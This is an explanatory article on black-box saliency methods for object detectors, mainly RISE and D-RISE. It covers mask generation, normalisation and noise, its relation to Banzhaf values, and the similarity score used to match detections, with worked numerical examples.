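# Black-box saliency maps for object detectors: random masking and what it shows about reliance on context

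## What an object detector outputs and what a saliency map adds

An object detector is a computer-vision model that takes an image and returns a list of the objects in it. Each entry, called a detection, consists of a bounding box (an upright rectangle around the object), a class label such as "person" or "sink", and a confidence between 0 and 1. Cars, surveillance cameras and factory robots use detectors, and the people responsible for these systems sometimes need to know why a box did or didn't appear. The list of detections doesn't include the reason, and a saliency map is one attempt to provide it. The map is a grid of numbers the size of the image, usually drawn over it as a heat map, and each number represents how much one pixel matters to one output of the model.

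Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, computed such maps for image classifiers, models that give a whole image a probability for each class. They hid random parts of the image thousands of times and recorded how the probability changed. In one example, a classifier gave some probability to "cow" for a photograph of sheep, and the map for "cow" highlighted the one black sheep. The researchers suspect that the training data contained few black sheep. Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps*, extended the method to detectors and called it D-RISE.

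### From an image to a short list of boxes

Most detectors compute far more boxes than they return. In the D-RISE paper Petsiuk and colleagues write each candidate box, or proposal, as a vector:

$$d_i = [L_i, O_i, P_i]$$

$L_i$ holds the coordinates of two opposite corners of the box. $O_i$ is the objectness, the probability that the box contains an object of any class. $P_i$ holds the class probabilities, one for each of the $C$ classes the detector can recognize. $C$ is 80 for COCO, the collection of everyday photographs that researchers most often use to train and compare detectors. Some detectors output no objectness, so their vectors contain only $L_i$ and $P_i$.

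To compare two boxes, detectors and their explanation methods use intersection over union (IoU), the area that the boxes share divided by the area they cover together:

$$\mathrm{IoU}(A, B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Intersection over union (IoU) is 1 for identical boxes and 0 for boxes that do not overlap. The same shift lowers it much more for small boxes. Moving a 100-by-100-pixel box sideways by 10 pixels gives an IoU of 0.82 with the original, while the same shift gives 0.33 for a 20-by-20 box.

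Two steps turn the proposals into detections. Confidence thresholding discards every proposal whose score is below a cutoff. Non-maximum suppression (NMS) then removes duplicates. It keeps the highest-scoring proposal and deletes the others (usually only those of the same class) whose IoU with it exceeds a set limit. It repeats this with the highest-scoring proposal left until each one has been kept or deleted.

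A two-stage detector first finds regions that probably hold an object, then classifies and refines each region with a second network. The standard example is Faster R-CNN. On an image of 1000 by 600 pixels, its first stage scores roughly 20,000 reference boxes for objectness, NMS with an IoU limit of 0.7 leaves about 2,000, and at test time the best 300 or so go on to the second stage (Ren, He and colleagues, 2015, *Faster R-CNN*). Ren and colleagues call these boxes, which have no class yet, proposals. In D-RISE, the word means the candidates that carry class probabilities, including weak ones and duplicates. Petsiuk and colleagues list Faster R-CNN among the detectors without an objectness score because its final vectors do not include the score computed in the first stage.

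A one-stage detector predicts boxes and class probabilities for the whole image in one pass. In *You Only Look Once*, Redmon, Divvala and colleagues (2015) divided the image into a 7 by 7 grid, and their network, YOLO, predicted two boxes per cell, 98 in all. They trained each box's confidence to equal the probability of an object times the IoU between the predicted and true boxes, so it reflects both whether an object is there and how well the box fits it. Multiplying this confidence by the class probability gives the score used for thresholding.

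A transformer detector outputs a fixed number of predictions and is trained not to duplicate them. Carion, Massa and colleagues introduced the first, DETR, in *End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers* (2020). Each of its learned "object queries" outputs either one box or the label "no object". During training, every real object is matched with exactly one query, which makes NMS unnecessary. The usual number of queries on COCO is 100, according to the review *Object Detection with Transformers* (2023).

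Jocher, Qiu and colleagues (2026) note in *Ultralytics YOLO26* that most detectors built on convolutional networks still need NMS. Their own model has two output layers. The default layer returns at most 300 detections without NMS. The other returns 8,400 candidates, each with four coordinates and a score per class but no separate objectness, and relies on NMS to remove duplicates. Anyone explaining such a model must first choose which of the two outputs to explain.

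### Why the box is not the explanation

A detector draws a box around each object it finds, and a saliency map shows which pixels contributed to that detection. Petsiuk and colleagues use their maps to answer the objection that the box already gives this information. The maps show that pixels inside the box matter unequally. A cat's face counts for more than its body, and the logo on a laptop's lid counts for more than the rest of the lid. Pixels outside the box can also matter. Ski poles contribute to a detection of skis, and a tap contributes to a detection of a sink whose box does not include it.

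Those pictures are hand-picked, but the way detectors work gives an independent reason to expect the same thing. In one version of Faster R-CNN, each first-stage prediction draws on a window of the image about 228 pixels wide. The smallest square reference box is 128 pixels wide, so the window has about three times its area and includes a good deal of its surroundings. The largest is 512 pixels wide, and the window covers only a fifth of it. Ren and colleagues note that the first stage can still output a box larger than the region it draws on, because the middle of an object is often enough to guess roughly where its edges are. In YOLO and DETR, every box can depend on the entire image. Training doesn't tie the evidence to the box either, because the loss functions compare labels and coordinates with human annotations and have no term for which pixels the right answer came from.

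An object's context is everything else in the image. A detector that uses context is not necessarily at fault, since people also recognise objects partly by their surroundings. Petsiuk and colleagues cite experiments on this going back to 1982, along with work showing that context helps machines too. Redmon and colleagues report that YOLO mistook background for an object less than half as often as Fast R-CNN, the predecessor of Faster R-CNN, and they credit YOLO's access to the whole image. The two detectors differ in many other ways, so this comparison cannot isolate the effect of context. The explanation is still plausible, because a patch of background that resembles an object on its own may not resemble one when the rest of the scene is visible.

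The boundary between an object and its context depends partly on how people happened to label the data. A tap counts as context for a sink in COCO because the annotators did not treat it as part of the sink, so a detector that uses the tap to detect the sink is hardly making a mistake.

A shortcut is a cue that goes with a class in the training data but fails when conditions change. Petsiuk and colleagues mention grass as a cue for cows and a road as a cue for cars. These cues may work well on ordinary photographs, but they will mislead a model that has to find a cow in a barn or a car in a showroom. Both are context, but a shortcut can also sit on the object or at its edge. For D-RISE, Petsiuk and colleagues deliberately created a shortcut by putting a blue dot at the top left corner of the box around every fire hydrant in the training images. The detector they trained on those images could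 then report a hydrant where there was only a dot. A saliency map can show that a road mattered to a detection, but whether the road is a shortcut depends on where the detector will have to work, and no single image contains that information.

### Black-box and white-box access

White-box methods for computing saliency maps use the model's internals: weights, gradients (how much the output would change with a tiny change in an internal value or pixel) or activations (the intermediate values the network computes). Grad-CAM, for example, weights the activation maps of one layer by the gradient of a class score. Black-box methods use only the model's inputs and outputs.

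The literature uses "black-box" and "white-box" inconsistently. Two methods from 2017 are called "black-box" although they need gradients, so Petsiuk and colleagues insist on a stricter definition that rules out any access to internal parameters. Seyedmomeni and Keyvanrad (2025), in *Explaining What Machines See*, apply the terms to models instead of methods, calling a short decision tree a white box and every deep network a black box. For choosing between D-RISE and Grad-CAM, only access to the model's internals matters.

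The main advantage of black-box methods is their generality. D-RISE works on both YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN, which have very different designs, whereas some white-box methods need new code for every new type of layer. Black-box methods can also examine a commercial model that is available only as an online service. They measure the model's behaviour directly, such as whether hiding the tap lowers the score for the sink, without relying on a theory of what gradients or activations mean. Andres, Martinez-Seras and colleagues (2024), in *On the Black-box Explainability of Object Detection Models*, add that thresholding and NMS interfere with gradient-based methods in particular.

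The published version of D-RISE compares full vectors of class probabilities, but an online service may return only final boxes with one label each. Andres and colleagues mention a later method, BODEM, for the extreme case in which only the box coordinates are available.

White-box methods are much faster. With 5,000 masked copies of an image, D-RISE took about 70 seconds per image for YOLOv3 and 170 seconds for Faster R-CNN on a data-centre graphics card of the time, though one run covers all the detections in the image. A gradient method typically needs only one or two passes through the network. Newer hardware shortens both times but leaves their ratio about the same. Petsiuk and colleagues therefore accept that white-box methods are better suited to large-scale and real-time work. One to three minutes per image is still practical for an engineer examining a dozen puzzling detections.

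### Why a classifier's method does not carry over as it stands

Researchers developed most saliency methods for classifiers, which output a fixed list of class scores, with the score for "cow" in the same position for every image. One can therefore test whether a region matters to "cow" by hiding the region, running the model again and comparing the new "cow" score with the original.

A detector returns many boxes, each with its own scores, so a saliency map has to explain a particular box. Explaining only that box's class score leaves out its position and size. The map may show why the label is "person" but not why the box ends at the knees. When Petsiuk and colleagues applied Grad-CAM to the class scores of YOLOv3, the maps highlighted all objects of similar classes, because each activation map in that network is used for many detections.

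Masking can also make it hard to find the same detection again. Suppose the target detection, the box and label to be explained, is a bus, and a mask hides part of it. The new box may be a few pixels narrower, or NMS may keep a neighbouring proposal instead of the original. The confidence may also slip from just above the threshold to just below it, which removes the bus from the list although the model's response to it has barely changed. DETR's fixed set of queries does not remove the difficulty, because no query is tied to the bus and a different one may output it on the masked image. Measuring how much the output changed therefore requires a rule for which part of the output to compare with the target detection.

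D-RISE supplies such a rule. It builds on a line of methods that hide parts of the image and measure how the score changes. Zeiler and Fergus introduced this approach for neural networks in 2014 with sliding-window occlusion, which moves a grey square across the image and records how far the class score drops at each position. This tests one region of one size at a time. LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin published in 2016, hides random combinations of superpixels (patches of neighbouring pixels of similar colour) and fits a simple model to the resulting scores. The model is typically linear, according to *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026), and the weight of each superpixel in it is that superpixel's importance. Petsiuk and colleagues objected that superpixels may not match the regions a network uses and that a linear model may approximate a complicated one poorly. RISE uses neither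 superpixels nor a linear model. It defines a pixel's importance as the average score over the random masks that leave the pixel visible. D-RISE keeps those masks but replaces the class score with a similarity score, which measures how well the detector's output on a masked image still reproduces the target detection. Andres and colleagues describe SODEx, a 2021 method that instead adapts LIME to the detector YOLOv4. *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (2026) identifies a limitation that the methods in this line still share, which is that they reduce everything to one score per region. If a detector needs at least one of the tap and the basin, but not both, a single score for each cannot express that.

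## Estimating importance by hiding random parts of the image

RISE works with any function $f$ that takes an image and returns a number. For a classifier, $f$ is the probability of one class. Petsiuk and colleagues also tried a captioning model, with $f$ as the probability of the next word given the image and the words so far. For the caption "A horse and carriage on a city street", they obtained separate maps for "horse" and "carriage". D-RISE therefore only has to supply a different $f$.

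### Importance as an average score

Let $I$ be the image, $\lambda$ one of its pixels and $M$ a random mask, a grid the size of the image with a 1 for every visible pixel and a 0 for every hidden one. Multiplying the image by the mask pixel by pixel, written $I \odot M$, sets the hidden pixels to zero. RISE defines the importance of $\lambda$ as the expected score given that $\lambda$ is visible:

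$$S(\lambda) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(I \odot M) \mid M(\lambda) = 1\big]$$

If the model needs the pixel, scores tend to be higher for the masks that show it, and the average is high.

The definition treats each pixel separately, but a short derivation turns it into one sum for the whole map. Let $p$ be the keep probability, the chance that a random mask leaves a given pixel visible. First, write the expectation as a sum over every possible mask $m$, each score weighted by the probability of $m$ among the masks that show the pixel:

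$$S(\lambda) = \sum_m f(I \odot m)\, \frac{P[M = m \text{ and } M(\lambda) = 1]}{p}$$

The numerator equals $P[M=m]$ if $m$ shows the pixel and 0 if $m$ hides it. Since $m(\lambda)$ is itself 1 or 0 in those two cases, the numerator is just $m(\lambda)\,P[M=m]$. Therefore

$$S(\lambda) = \frac{1}{p} \sum_m f(I \odot m)\, m(\lambda)\, P[M = m]$$

The map is thus a weighted sum of masks, and a mask that leaves the score high has a large weight. There are far too many masks to add up, so RISE draws $N$ of them at random and uses their average. This is a Monte Carlo estimate:

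$$\hat S(\lambda) = \frac{1}{pN} \sum_{i=1}^{N} f(I \odot M_i)\, M_i(\lambda)$$

In code, this is a loop that masks the image, runs the model, multiplies the mask by the score and adds the result to a running total. A classifier returns scores for all its classes at once, so the same $N$ runs produce a map for every class.

Some published formulas omit the factor $1/p$. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) includes it, but *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026), which uses RISE as a model-independent control when comparing other explanation methods, does not. Omitting the factor multiplies every value in the map by $p$. The pixels keep the same ranking, but maps made with different keep probabilities no longer share a scale.

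### Making the masks

The simplest random mask would hide or show each pixel independently. Petsiuk and colleagues reject it for two reasons. Slight changes to individual pixels can have adversarial effects, meaning that they shift a network's score a great deal without changing anything a person would notice. An image of 224 by 224 pixels also has $2^{50176}$ such masks, and a larger space of masks takes more samples to estimate well. Their recipe has three steps instead:

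1. Draw a coarse grid of $h \times w$ cells and make each cell visible with probability $p$, independently of the others. All the pixels in a region now appear or disappear more or less together, and a 7 by 7 grid has only $2^{49}$ patterns, about 560 trillion.
2. Enlarge the grid to slightly more than the size of the image by bilinear interpolation, which gives each pixel a weighted average of the nearest cells. The masked image then has no sharp artificial edges, and the finished map is smooth.
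3. Crop an area the size of the image at a random offset of up to one cell in each direction. Without this shift, every map would be a smooth interpolation of the same 49 numbers, one per cell. The shift lets the boundaries between cells fall anywhere on an object.

For a 7 by 7 grid and a 224-pixel image, the nominal cell size is 224/7 = 32 pixels. The recipe enlarges the grid to 8 × 32 = 256 pixels and cuts out a 224-pixel square. The seven cells now span 256 pixels, so each is about 37 pixels wide.

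After the second step, mask values range from 0 to 1, so a pixel can be partly visible. The estimate then weights each score by the pixel's visibility, so it no longer exactly matches the conditional expectation in the definition. Dividing by $p$ is still correct because interpolation does not change a pixel's average visibility. The practical drawback is blur, which spreads the importance of a small detail over roughly the width of a cell.

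Petsiuk and colleagues used this 7 by 7 grid with $p = 0.5$ throughout their experiments. By trial, they settled on 4,000 masks for the image classifier VGG16 and 8,000 for ResNet50, another classifier. Sakowicz (2022), in *Generating detailed saliency maps using model-agnostic methods*, points out that a random grid can leave the image entirely visible or entirely hidden, and running the model on such an image doesn't help distinguish one region from another. This almost never happens on a 7 by 7 grid at $p = 0.5$, but at $p = 1/49$ more than a third of the masks would hide everything.

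### A worked example with four cells

Suppose an image consists of four cells, A, B, C and D, and $p = 0.5$, so that all 16 masks are equally likely. The score depends only on A and C:

| Visible cells | Score |
|---|---|
| A and C | 0.8 |
| A but not C | 0.6 |
| C but not A | 0.2 |
| neither A nor C | 0 |

Each row covers four masks, because B and D can be visible or hidden without any effect.

When A is visible, C is visible half the time, so the importance of A is (0.8 + 0.6)/2 = 0.7. The importance of C is (0.8 + 0.2)/2 = 0.5. Whether B is visible is independent of whether A or C is, so all four rows remain equally likely when B is visible, and the importance of B is (0.8 + 0.6 + 0.2 + 0)/4 = 0.4. The same holds for D.

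Cells B and D have no effect on the score, yet their value is 0.4, because RISE gives an irrelevant cell the mean score over all masks rather than zero. This offset is the same across the whole map and makes raw values easy to misread. A's value is only 1.4 times C's, although A adds three times as much to the score. Here a value of 0.4 indicates no effect, but on an image with a mean score of 0.1 it would be strong evidence that the cell matters.

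Subtracting the mean score fixes this. The centred values are 0.3 for A, 0.1 for C, and 0 for B and D. To see what they measure in general, let $V$ be the average score when a cell is visible and $H$ the average when it is hidden. The overall mean $\mu$ combines the two in proportion to how often each case occurs:

$$\mu = pV + (1-p)H \quad\Rightarrow\quad V - \mu = (1-p)(V - H)$$

The centred value is therefore $(1-p)$ times the change in average score from showing the cell. For A, $H$ is (0.2 + 0)/2 = 0.1, and 0.5 × (0.7 − 0.1) = 0.3. For C, $H$ is (0.6 + 0)/2 = 0.3, and 0.5 × (0.5 − 0.3) = 0.1. A negative centred value means the score is higher, on average, when the cell is hidden. The sign of a raw RISE value can't show this, because probabilities are never negative.

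Centring doesn't change the ranking of the pixels, but it affects how people read the colours. Brunke, Agrawal and George (2021), in *Evaluating Input Perturbation Methods for Interpreting CNNs and Saliency Map Comparison*, rescale each map to run from 0 to 1 and describe light pixels as supporting the prediction and dark pixels as opposing it. On that scale, B and D would be the darkest of the four cells, although neither opposes the prediction. Finding regions that count against a prediction requires the centred map and a colour scale with a fixed colour for zero.

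### Sampling noise

A map from a few thousand random masks contains errors, and their size depends on a detail of the normalisation. Take a run of $N = 5{,}000$ masks with $p = 0.5$, in which the scores have a mean $\mu$ of 0.4 and a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 0.2, and consider a pixel that has no influence. About 2,500 of the masks will show it. If the code adds up the scores for those masks and divides by the number that actually showed the pixel, the standard error is

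$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{pN}} = \frac{0.2}{\sqrt{2500}} = 0.004$$

The RISE formula divides by the expected count $pN$ instead, whatever the actual count was. The standard error is then

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2 + (1-p)\mu^2}{pN}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.04 + 0.08}{2500}} \approx 0.007$$

The extra error comes from random variation in how often the pixel is visible. The count typically differs from the expected 2,500 by about 35. If a pixel is visible 35 more times than expected, the 35 extra scores of about 0.4 raise its value by nearly 0.006, even though the pixel is no more important.

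This extra term grows with the mean score, so it is largest for an object that the model recognises under almost any mask. If the scores average 0.9 and vary by 0.05, the standard error is 0.001 with the actual count and 0.013 with the expected count. This can be fixed without running the model again, either by dividing each pixel's total by the sum of its own mask values or by subtracting the mean score from every $f(I \odot M_i)$ before weighting the masks. The second option gives the centred map directly. In the first example it also lowers the standard error to about 0.003, because an error in the overall mean shifts all the pixels equally and cancels.

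All these figures are approximate because they assume that every mask value is zero or one. Enlarged masks also contain intermediate values, so their values vary less. Neighbouring pixels have similar mask values and therefore similar errors, so the noise in a RISE map appears as smooth blotches about as wide as a cell. These are easy to mistake for regions that the model uses.

Petsiuk and colleagues show failures of this kind in their appendix. In two of the examples, the map picks out the important features but also has background noise, which they attribute partly to sampling only a subset of the masks. They found noise especially where objects differ in size. Their average scores on the deletion test, which removes pixels in the map's order of importance, hardly changed over three independent runs. These stable averages are weak evidence that any single map is reliable, because errors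 in individual maps largely cancel when averaged over the ImageNet validation set.

Brunke and colleagues ran RISE on ResNet50 three times per image, with 32,768 new masks each time, and measured the distances between the resulting maps. Of 1,000 randomly chosen ImageNet photographs, 389 met their criterion for convergence. They had set the cutoff at the peak of the histogram of distances, so many images were likely to fail, and 39 percent is not a general success rate for RISE. For a photograph of a bull mastiff, the three final maps were almost indistinguishable, but after 8,000 masks, the number Petsiuk and colleagues used, some pairs of maps were still too far apart to meet the criterion.

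The maps for a photograph of several goldfish did not converge at $p = 0.5$. Brunke and colleagues suggest that half-hidden images nearly always show at least one fish, so the score stays high whatever the mask. Their formula also divides by the expected count, which is most harmful when scores stay high in this way. With $p = 0.1$ the goldfish maps did converge, though only as the number of masks approached 32,768. Better normalisation might have prevented some of the other failures too, but their experiment cannot show how many.

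The standard error falls with the square root of $N$, so halving it takes four times as many masks. It does not depend on the number of cells, but a finer grid is still noisier because each smaller cell usually has less effect on the score. Sakowicz found that grids finer than 12 by 12 gave noisy maps unless $N$ exceeded 10,000.

*GeoXplain* (2026), which applies saliency methods to weather-forecasting models, reports how well maps from independent sets of masks agree. The average correlation was about 0.06 with 32 masks and 0.68 with 1,024. These numbers fit a simple model in which each map is a fixed signal plus independent noise whose variance falls as $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of masks. Under that model, if $r$ is the correlation between two maps, $r/(1-r)$ grows in proportion to $N$, so a correlation of 0.06 at 32 masks implies 0.67 at 1,024. The same rule would give about 0.89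 at 4,000 masks and 0.94 at 8,000. These extrapolations apply only to the models and settings tested, and the tests covered only nine cases.

The same check can be done without running the model again, by splitting the masks from one run into two halves, computing a map from each half and correlating the maps. If the halves correlate at $r$, two complete runs should correlate at about $2r/(1+r)$, so 0.8 between halves means roughly 0.89 between runs. A low correlation can mean that there were too few masks or, as with the goldfish, that no single region makes much difference and there is little signal to find.

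### RISE among removal-based methods

*Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) describes 26 explanation methods as variations on removing parts of the input and measuring the effect. Three choices define each method: how it removes a part, which behaviour of the model it measures, and how it summarises the results for each part. RISE and the older masking methods make nearly the same first two choices. They all replace hidden pixels with zeros or another default value and measure the model's prediction.

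| Method | Replacement for hidden parts | Behaviour measured | Summary for each part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | zeros | prediction | drop in score when only this part is hidden |
| LIME (images) | default values, such as grey | prediction | weight in a fitted linear model |
| RISE | zeros | prediction | mean score when this part is visible |
| SHAP | values drawn from a data distribution | prediction | Shapley value |

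RISE is the only one of the 26 that uses the mean score when a part is visible. Occlusion needs far fewer runs, one for the full image and one for each part, or 50 for a 7 by 7 grid without overlaps. An exact RISE map on the same grid would take $2^{49}$ runs even without the random shifts, so RISE has to sample. However, occlusion can miss the importance of redundant parts. If a photograph shows two goldfish and either is enough for the model, hiding one at a time barely changes the score, so both appear unimportant, whereas RISE's random masks sometimes hide both at once.

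SHAP takes its summary, the Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, which studies how to divide the value that a group of players earns together. The Shapley value is a player's average contribution over all the orders in which the players could join. The Banzhaf value instead averages the contribution over all subsets of the other players. For an image, the players are cells, and the value of a group is the score when only those cells are visible. With $p = 0.5$, every subset is equally likely, so the Banzhaf value of a cell is exactly $V - H$.

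Covert and colleagues observe that RISE computes only the first term of this difference. Centring restores the second. At $p = 0.5$, a centred RISE value is half the Banzhaf value. The Banzhaf values in the four-cell example are 0.6 for A and 0.2 for C. Centring also ensures that a player who never changes the result receives zero, as it does under the Shapley and Banzhaf values. The raw map instead gives 0.4 to B and D, which never change the result.

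Shapley values also always add up to the difference between the score for the full image and the score with everything hidden. Banzhaf values do so in the four-cell example, where 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8, but only because the effects of A and C there are independent of each other. Covert and colleagues consider the Shapley value the most complete summary, partly for this reason, but allow that the choice may depend on the use. A heat map is used to compare regions, so low noise seems more important than a fixed total.

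The Banzhaf value has an advantage when it comes to noise. Wang and Jia (2022), in *Data Banzhaf*, used it to measure how much each training example contributes to a model. They estimated $V - H$ as RISE could, by averaging the scores with and without each player, dividing each sum by its own count, and reusing every sample for every player. The number of runs needed to estimate all $n$ values to a given accuracy then grows only with the logarithm of $n$. Drawing separate samples for each player multiplies the number of runs by a further factor of $n$. Wang and Jia also show that no way of sampling subsets would produce the Shapley value as the same difference between two averages.

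Linear regression can also produce the same numbers. Covert and colleagues prove that the weights of LIME's linear model are the Banzhaf values if LIME treats all subsets equally and doesn't penalize large weights. In the four-cell example, a linear model fits the scores perfectly, so a modest number of varied masks yields exactly 0.6 and 0.2. The difference between averages would still contain noise, because A and C would be visible together slightly more or less often than expected by chance. *Kernel Banzhaf* (2024) uses this regression and reports that it ranks the most important features more accurately than the difference between averages, especially on larger datasets. The method can't be used unchanged with RISE, because regression needs a fixed set of regions to assign weights to, and RISE's random shifts move the cells from mask to mask.

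## Scoring a masked image against one detection

D-RISE weights each mask by a similarity score instead of a class probability. To compute the score, it compares every proposal on the masked image with the target detection and keeps the best match.

### The detection vector and the similarity score

Each proposal is already a vector of box corners, objectness and class probabilities. Petsiuk and colleagues write the target in the same form, as a detection vector $d_t = [L_t, O_t, P_t]$. $L_t$ holds the corners of the target box, $O_t$ is 1, and $P_t$ is a one-hot vector, which has a 1 for the target's class and a 0 for every other class. The similarity between the target and a proposal $d_j$ is a product of three factors:

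$$s(d_t, d_j) = \mathrm{IoU}(L_t, L_j) \cdot \frac{P_t \cdot P_j}{\|P_t\|\,\|P_j\|} \cdot O_j$$

The first factor measures how well the boxes coincide. The second is the cosine similarity of the class probabilities, which is 1 when the two vectors have the same proportions and 0 when they have no class in common. For a one-hot target, this similarity simplifies to $p_c / \|P_j\|$, the proposal's probability for the target class $c$ divided by the length of its probability vector. The third factor is the proposal's objectness, which Petsiuk and colleagues leave out for detectors that do not output it.

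The weight of a mask is the highest similarity among all the proposals on the masked image:

$$w = \max_j \, s(d_t, d_j)$$

The maximum over proposals is necessary because the proposal that best fits the target may change from mask to mask. A sum would grow with the number of near-duplicates, and an average would be close to zero for every mask because most proposals lie elsewhere in the image.

### One mask worked through

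Suppose a detector recognises three classes, and the target is an object of class 1 in the box with corners (100, 100) and (200, 200). A mask hides part of the image, and the detector outputs three proposals:

| Proposal | Box | Class probabilities | Objectness | IoU | Cosine | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (110, 100, 210, 200) | (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.65 |
| B | (150, 100, 250, 200) | (0.95, 0.03, 0.02) | 0.98 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.33 |
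| C | (100, 100, 200, 200) | (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

Proposal A shares 90 × 100 = 9,000 pixels with the target, and together the two boxes cover 11,000, so the IoU is 0.82. The cosine is $0.6/\sqrt{0.6^2 + 0.3^2 + 0.1^2} = 0.88$. The product of the IoU, the cosine and the objectness of 0.9 is 0.65. Proposal B has a much higher probability for class 1 but lies half a box too far to the right, and C is in exactly the right place but has the wrong label. Both score lower than A, so the mask's weight is 0.65.

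Petsiuk and colleagues multiply the three factors so that a low value for any one of them makes the score low. Averaging them would give 0.87 for A, 0.77 for B and 0.69 for C. If C were the only detection left after masking, averaging would give the mask a weight of 0.69 even though the detector had changed the label to class 2. Multiplying gives it a weight of 0.12.

### The full algorithm

D-RISE has five steps:

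1. Generate $N$ random masks with the RISE recipe.
2. Convert each of the $T$ targets into a detection vector.
3. Multiply the image by each mask, run the detector on the result and collect all the proposals.
4. Compare every target with every proposal. For mask $i$ and target $t$, record the highest similarity, $w_i^t$.
5. For each target, add up the masks multiplied by their weights: $H_t = \sum_i w_i^t M_i$.

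Only the third step runs the detector, and it doesn't depend on the targets, so the same runs can be used for every target. In the example above, a second target with the same box but class 2 would get a weight of about 0.94 from proposal C without another run. MathWorks' documentation for *drise*, a D-RISE function for MATLAB, includes an example in which 16,384 masks produced maps for two vehicles in 35.5 seconds.

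It is still best to choose the targets before starting, because storing every proposal so that targets can be added later takes about 14 gigabytes with 8,400 candidates per image, 84 numbers per candidate, 5,000 masks and four bytes per number.

The sum in the last step is as sensitive as the RISE formula to how often each pixel happens to be visible. Microsoft's *Source code for vision_explanation_methods.explanations.drise* corrects this by subtracting the mean weight, which is equivalent to computing $\sum_i (w_i - \bar w) M_i$, the centred map up to a constant factor. The code then rescales each map to run from 0 to 1. This discards the position of zero, so regions that lower the score can only be identified from the map before rescaling.

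### Confidence and the cosine

The cosine depends only on the proportions of the class probabilities. Proposals with probabilities (0.90, 0.03, 0.03) and (0.30, 0.01, 0.01) therefore both have a cosine of 0.999 with a class 1 target. The probabilities need not sum to 1, because many detectors score each class independently, and others assign part of the probability to a "background" class that the vector may omit. If the detector also outputs objectness, that factor will usually lower a weak proposal's score. If it doesn't, a mask can cut the confidence by two thirds without changing the similarity.

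If the detector outputs a background probability, keeping it in the vector largely solves the problem. The two proposals become (0.90, 0.03, 0.03, 0.04) and (0.30, 0.01, 0.01, 0.68), and their cosine similarities with the target vector are 0.998 and 0.40.

Many detectors return only one label and one score per box, and released code has to construct the rest of the vector. Microsoft's *Source code for ml_wrappers.model.image_model_wrapper* keeps the score for the predicted class and divides the remainder equally among the other classes. Armory's *export.drise package*, part of a library for evaluating machine-learning models, does the same. If the score is $q$ and there are $n$ other classes, the cosine with a one-hot target of the same class is

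$$\frac{q}{\sqrt{q^2 + (1-q)^2/n}}$$

When the score falls from 0.9 to 0.3, the cosine falls from 1.00 to only 0.97 with 80 other classes, but to 0.60 with three. The map's sensitivity to lost confidence then depends on how many classes the detector has, which is a poor property for a measure of importance. Users of such code should check what it supplies as objectness. If it supplies a constant 1, the detection's own score is a better choice.

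*BSED* (2023), a method that estimates Shapley values for detections, keeps the maximum and a location factor but replaces the cosine with the proposal's score for the target class. Its stated reason is that the explanation should concern that class's score, whereas the cosine brings in the probabilities of all the classes. The change also restores differences in confidence, since class scores of 0.9 and 0.3 are used unchanged. Ambiguous proposals also receive lower values, since one split evenly between two classes has a cosine of 0.71 with either class but a class score of only 0.5.

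Implementations also differ in which class scores they use for the target. In XAITK-Saliency's *Tutorial*, the documentation of an open-source saliency toolkit, the target keeps the detector's class scores from the unmasked image. Suppose those scores were (0.6, 0.4, 0), and a mask hides whatever made class 2 plausible, changing them to (0.95, 0.05, 0). The cosine rises from 0.83 to nearly 1 against a one-hot target, but falls from 1 to 0.86 against the original scores. A map made with the one-hot target therefore shows what supports the label, while one made with the original scores shows what keeps the output as it was, including its uncertainty between classes. The two maps hardly differ for a detection with one dominant class.

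### A neighbour of the same class

The maximum runs over all the proposals in the image, so another object of the same class can supply the weight when a mask hides the target. For example, suppose two people stand close together and their boxes have an IoU of 0.33. For simplicity, suppose also that each person occupies one cell of the mask, kept with probability 0.5. The weight is 0.9 whenever the target person is visible, 0.33 when only the neighbour is visible, and 0 when neither is.

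| | Average weight when visible | Average weight when hidden | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target person | 0.90 | 0.165 | 0.735 |
| Neighbour | 0.615 | 0.45 | 0.165 |

In this example, the neighbour has no effect on the box around the target person, yet it appears to have more than a fifth of the target's importance. Someone looking at the heat map could easily mistake the colour over the neighbour for evidence that the detector uses one person as context for another.

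A minimum IoU removes this artefact. If proposals with an IoU below 0.5 count as zero, the neighbour's difference drops to zero, but the weight then jumps suddenly for boxes near the limit. In a dense crowd, neighbours may overlap the target by more than any sensible limit, so it helps to save the coordinates of the winning proposal for every mask. If the winning box is often on the neighbour, the colour there reflects the matching rule.

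The same shift lowers the IoU of a small box much more than that of a large one, so slight movements of a small box can affect the score more than changes in the class probabilities do. The saliency map for a small target may then mostly show which regions keep the box from moving.

### Detectors that return only their final list

Petsiuk and colleagues compare the target with the proposals the detector produces before thresholding and NMS. If the software returns only the final detections, a small change in the model's response can make the mask's weight jump.

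In the worked example, let each proposal's confidence be its objectness times its highest class probability. That gives 0.93 for B, 0.76 for C and 0.54 for A, so a cutoff of 0.5 keeps all three. If another mask lowers A's objectness from 0.9 to 0.8, its confidence falls to 0.48 and the detector drops it. A's similarity would have been 0.58, but the best remaining match is B, at 0.33. If no other boxes were left, the mask's weight would be zero.

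NMS can have the same effect. The helper function in Microsoft's wrapper compares all boxes regardless of label, with a default IoU limit of 0.5. Proposal C has a higher confidence than A and an IoU of 0.82 with it, so NMS would remove A, and the weight would be 0.33 instead of 0.65.

A map made from thresholded output is still meaningful, but it mainly measures whether the detection survives rather than how strong it remains. When a detection scores well above the cutoff, many masks weaken it without removing it, and the map shows less of that weakening. Nearly every mask removes a detection that is just above the cutoff. If it survives in 2 percent of 5,000 masks, the whole map is based on 100 of them. An implementation must also record a weight of zero when a masked image yields no detections, because skipping that mask discards the cases in which the hidden regions mattered most.

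The obvious remedy is to lower the cutoff, if the software allows it. Microsoft's wrapper and Armory's exporter both default to 0.5. MathWorks defaults to 0.5 for most of its detectors and 0.25 for YOLOX, but it also accepts a user's own detection function, which can return every box without suppressing duplicates. The example in XAITK-Saliency's documentation runs Faster R-CNN with a cutoff of 0.05.

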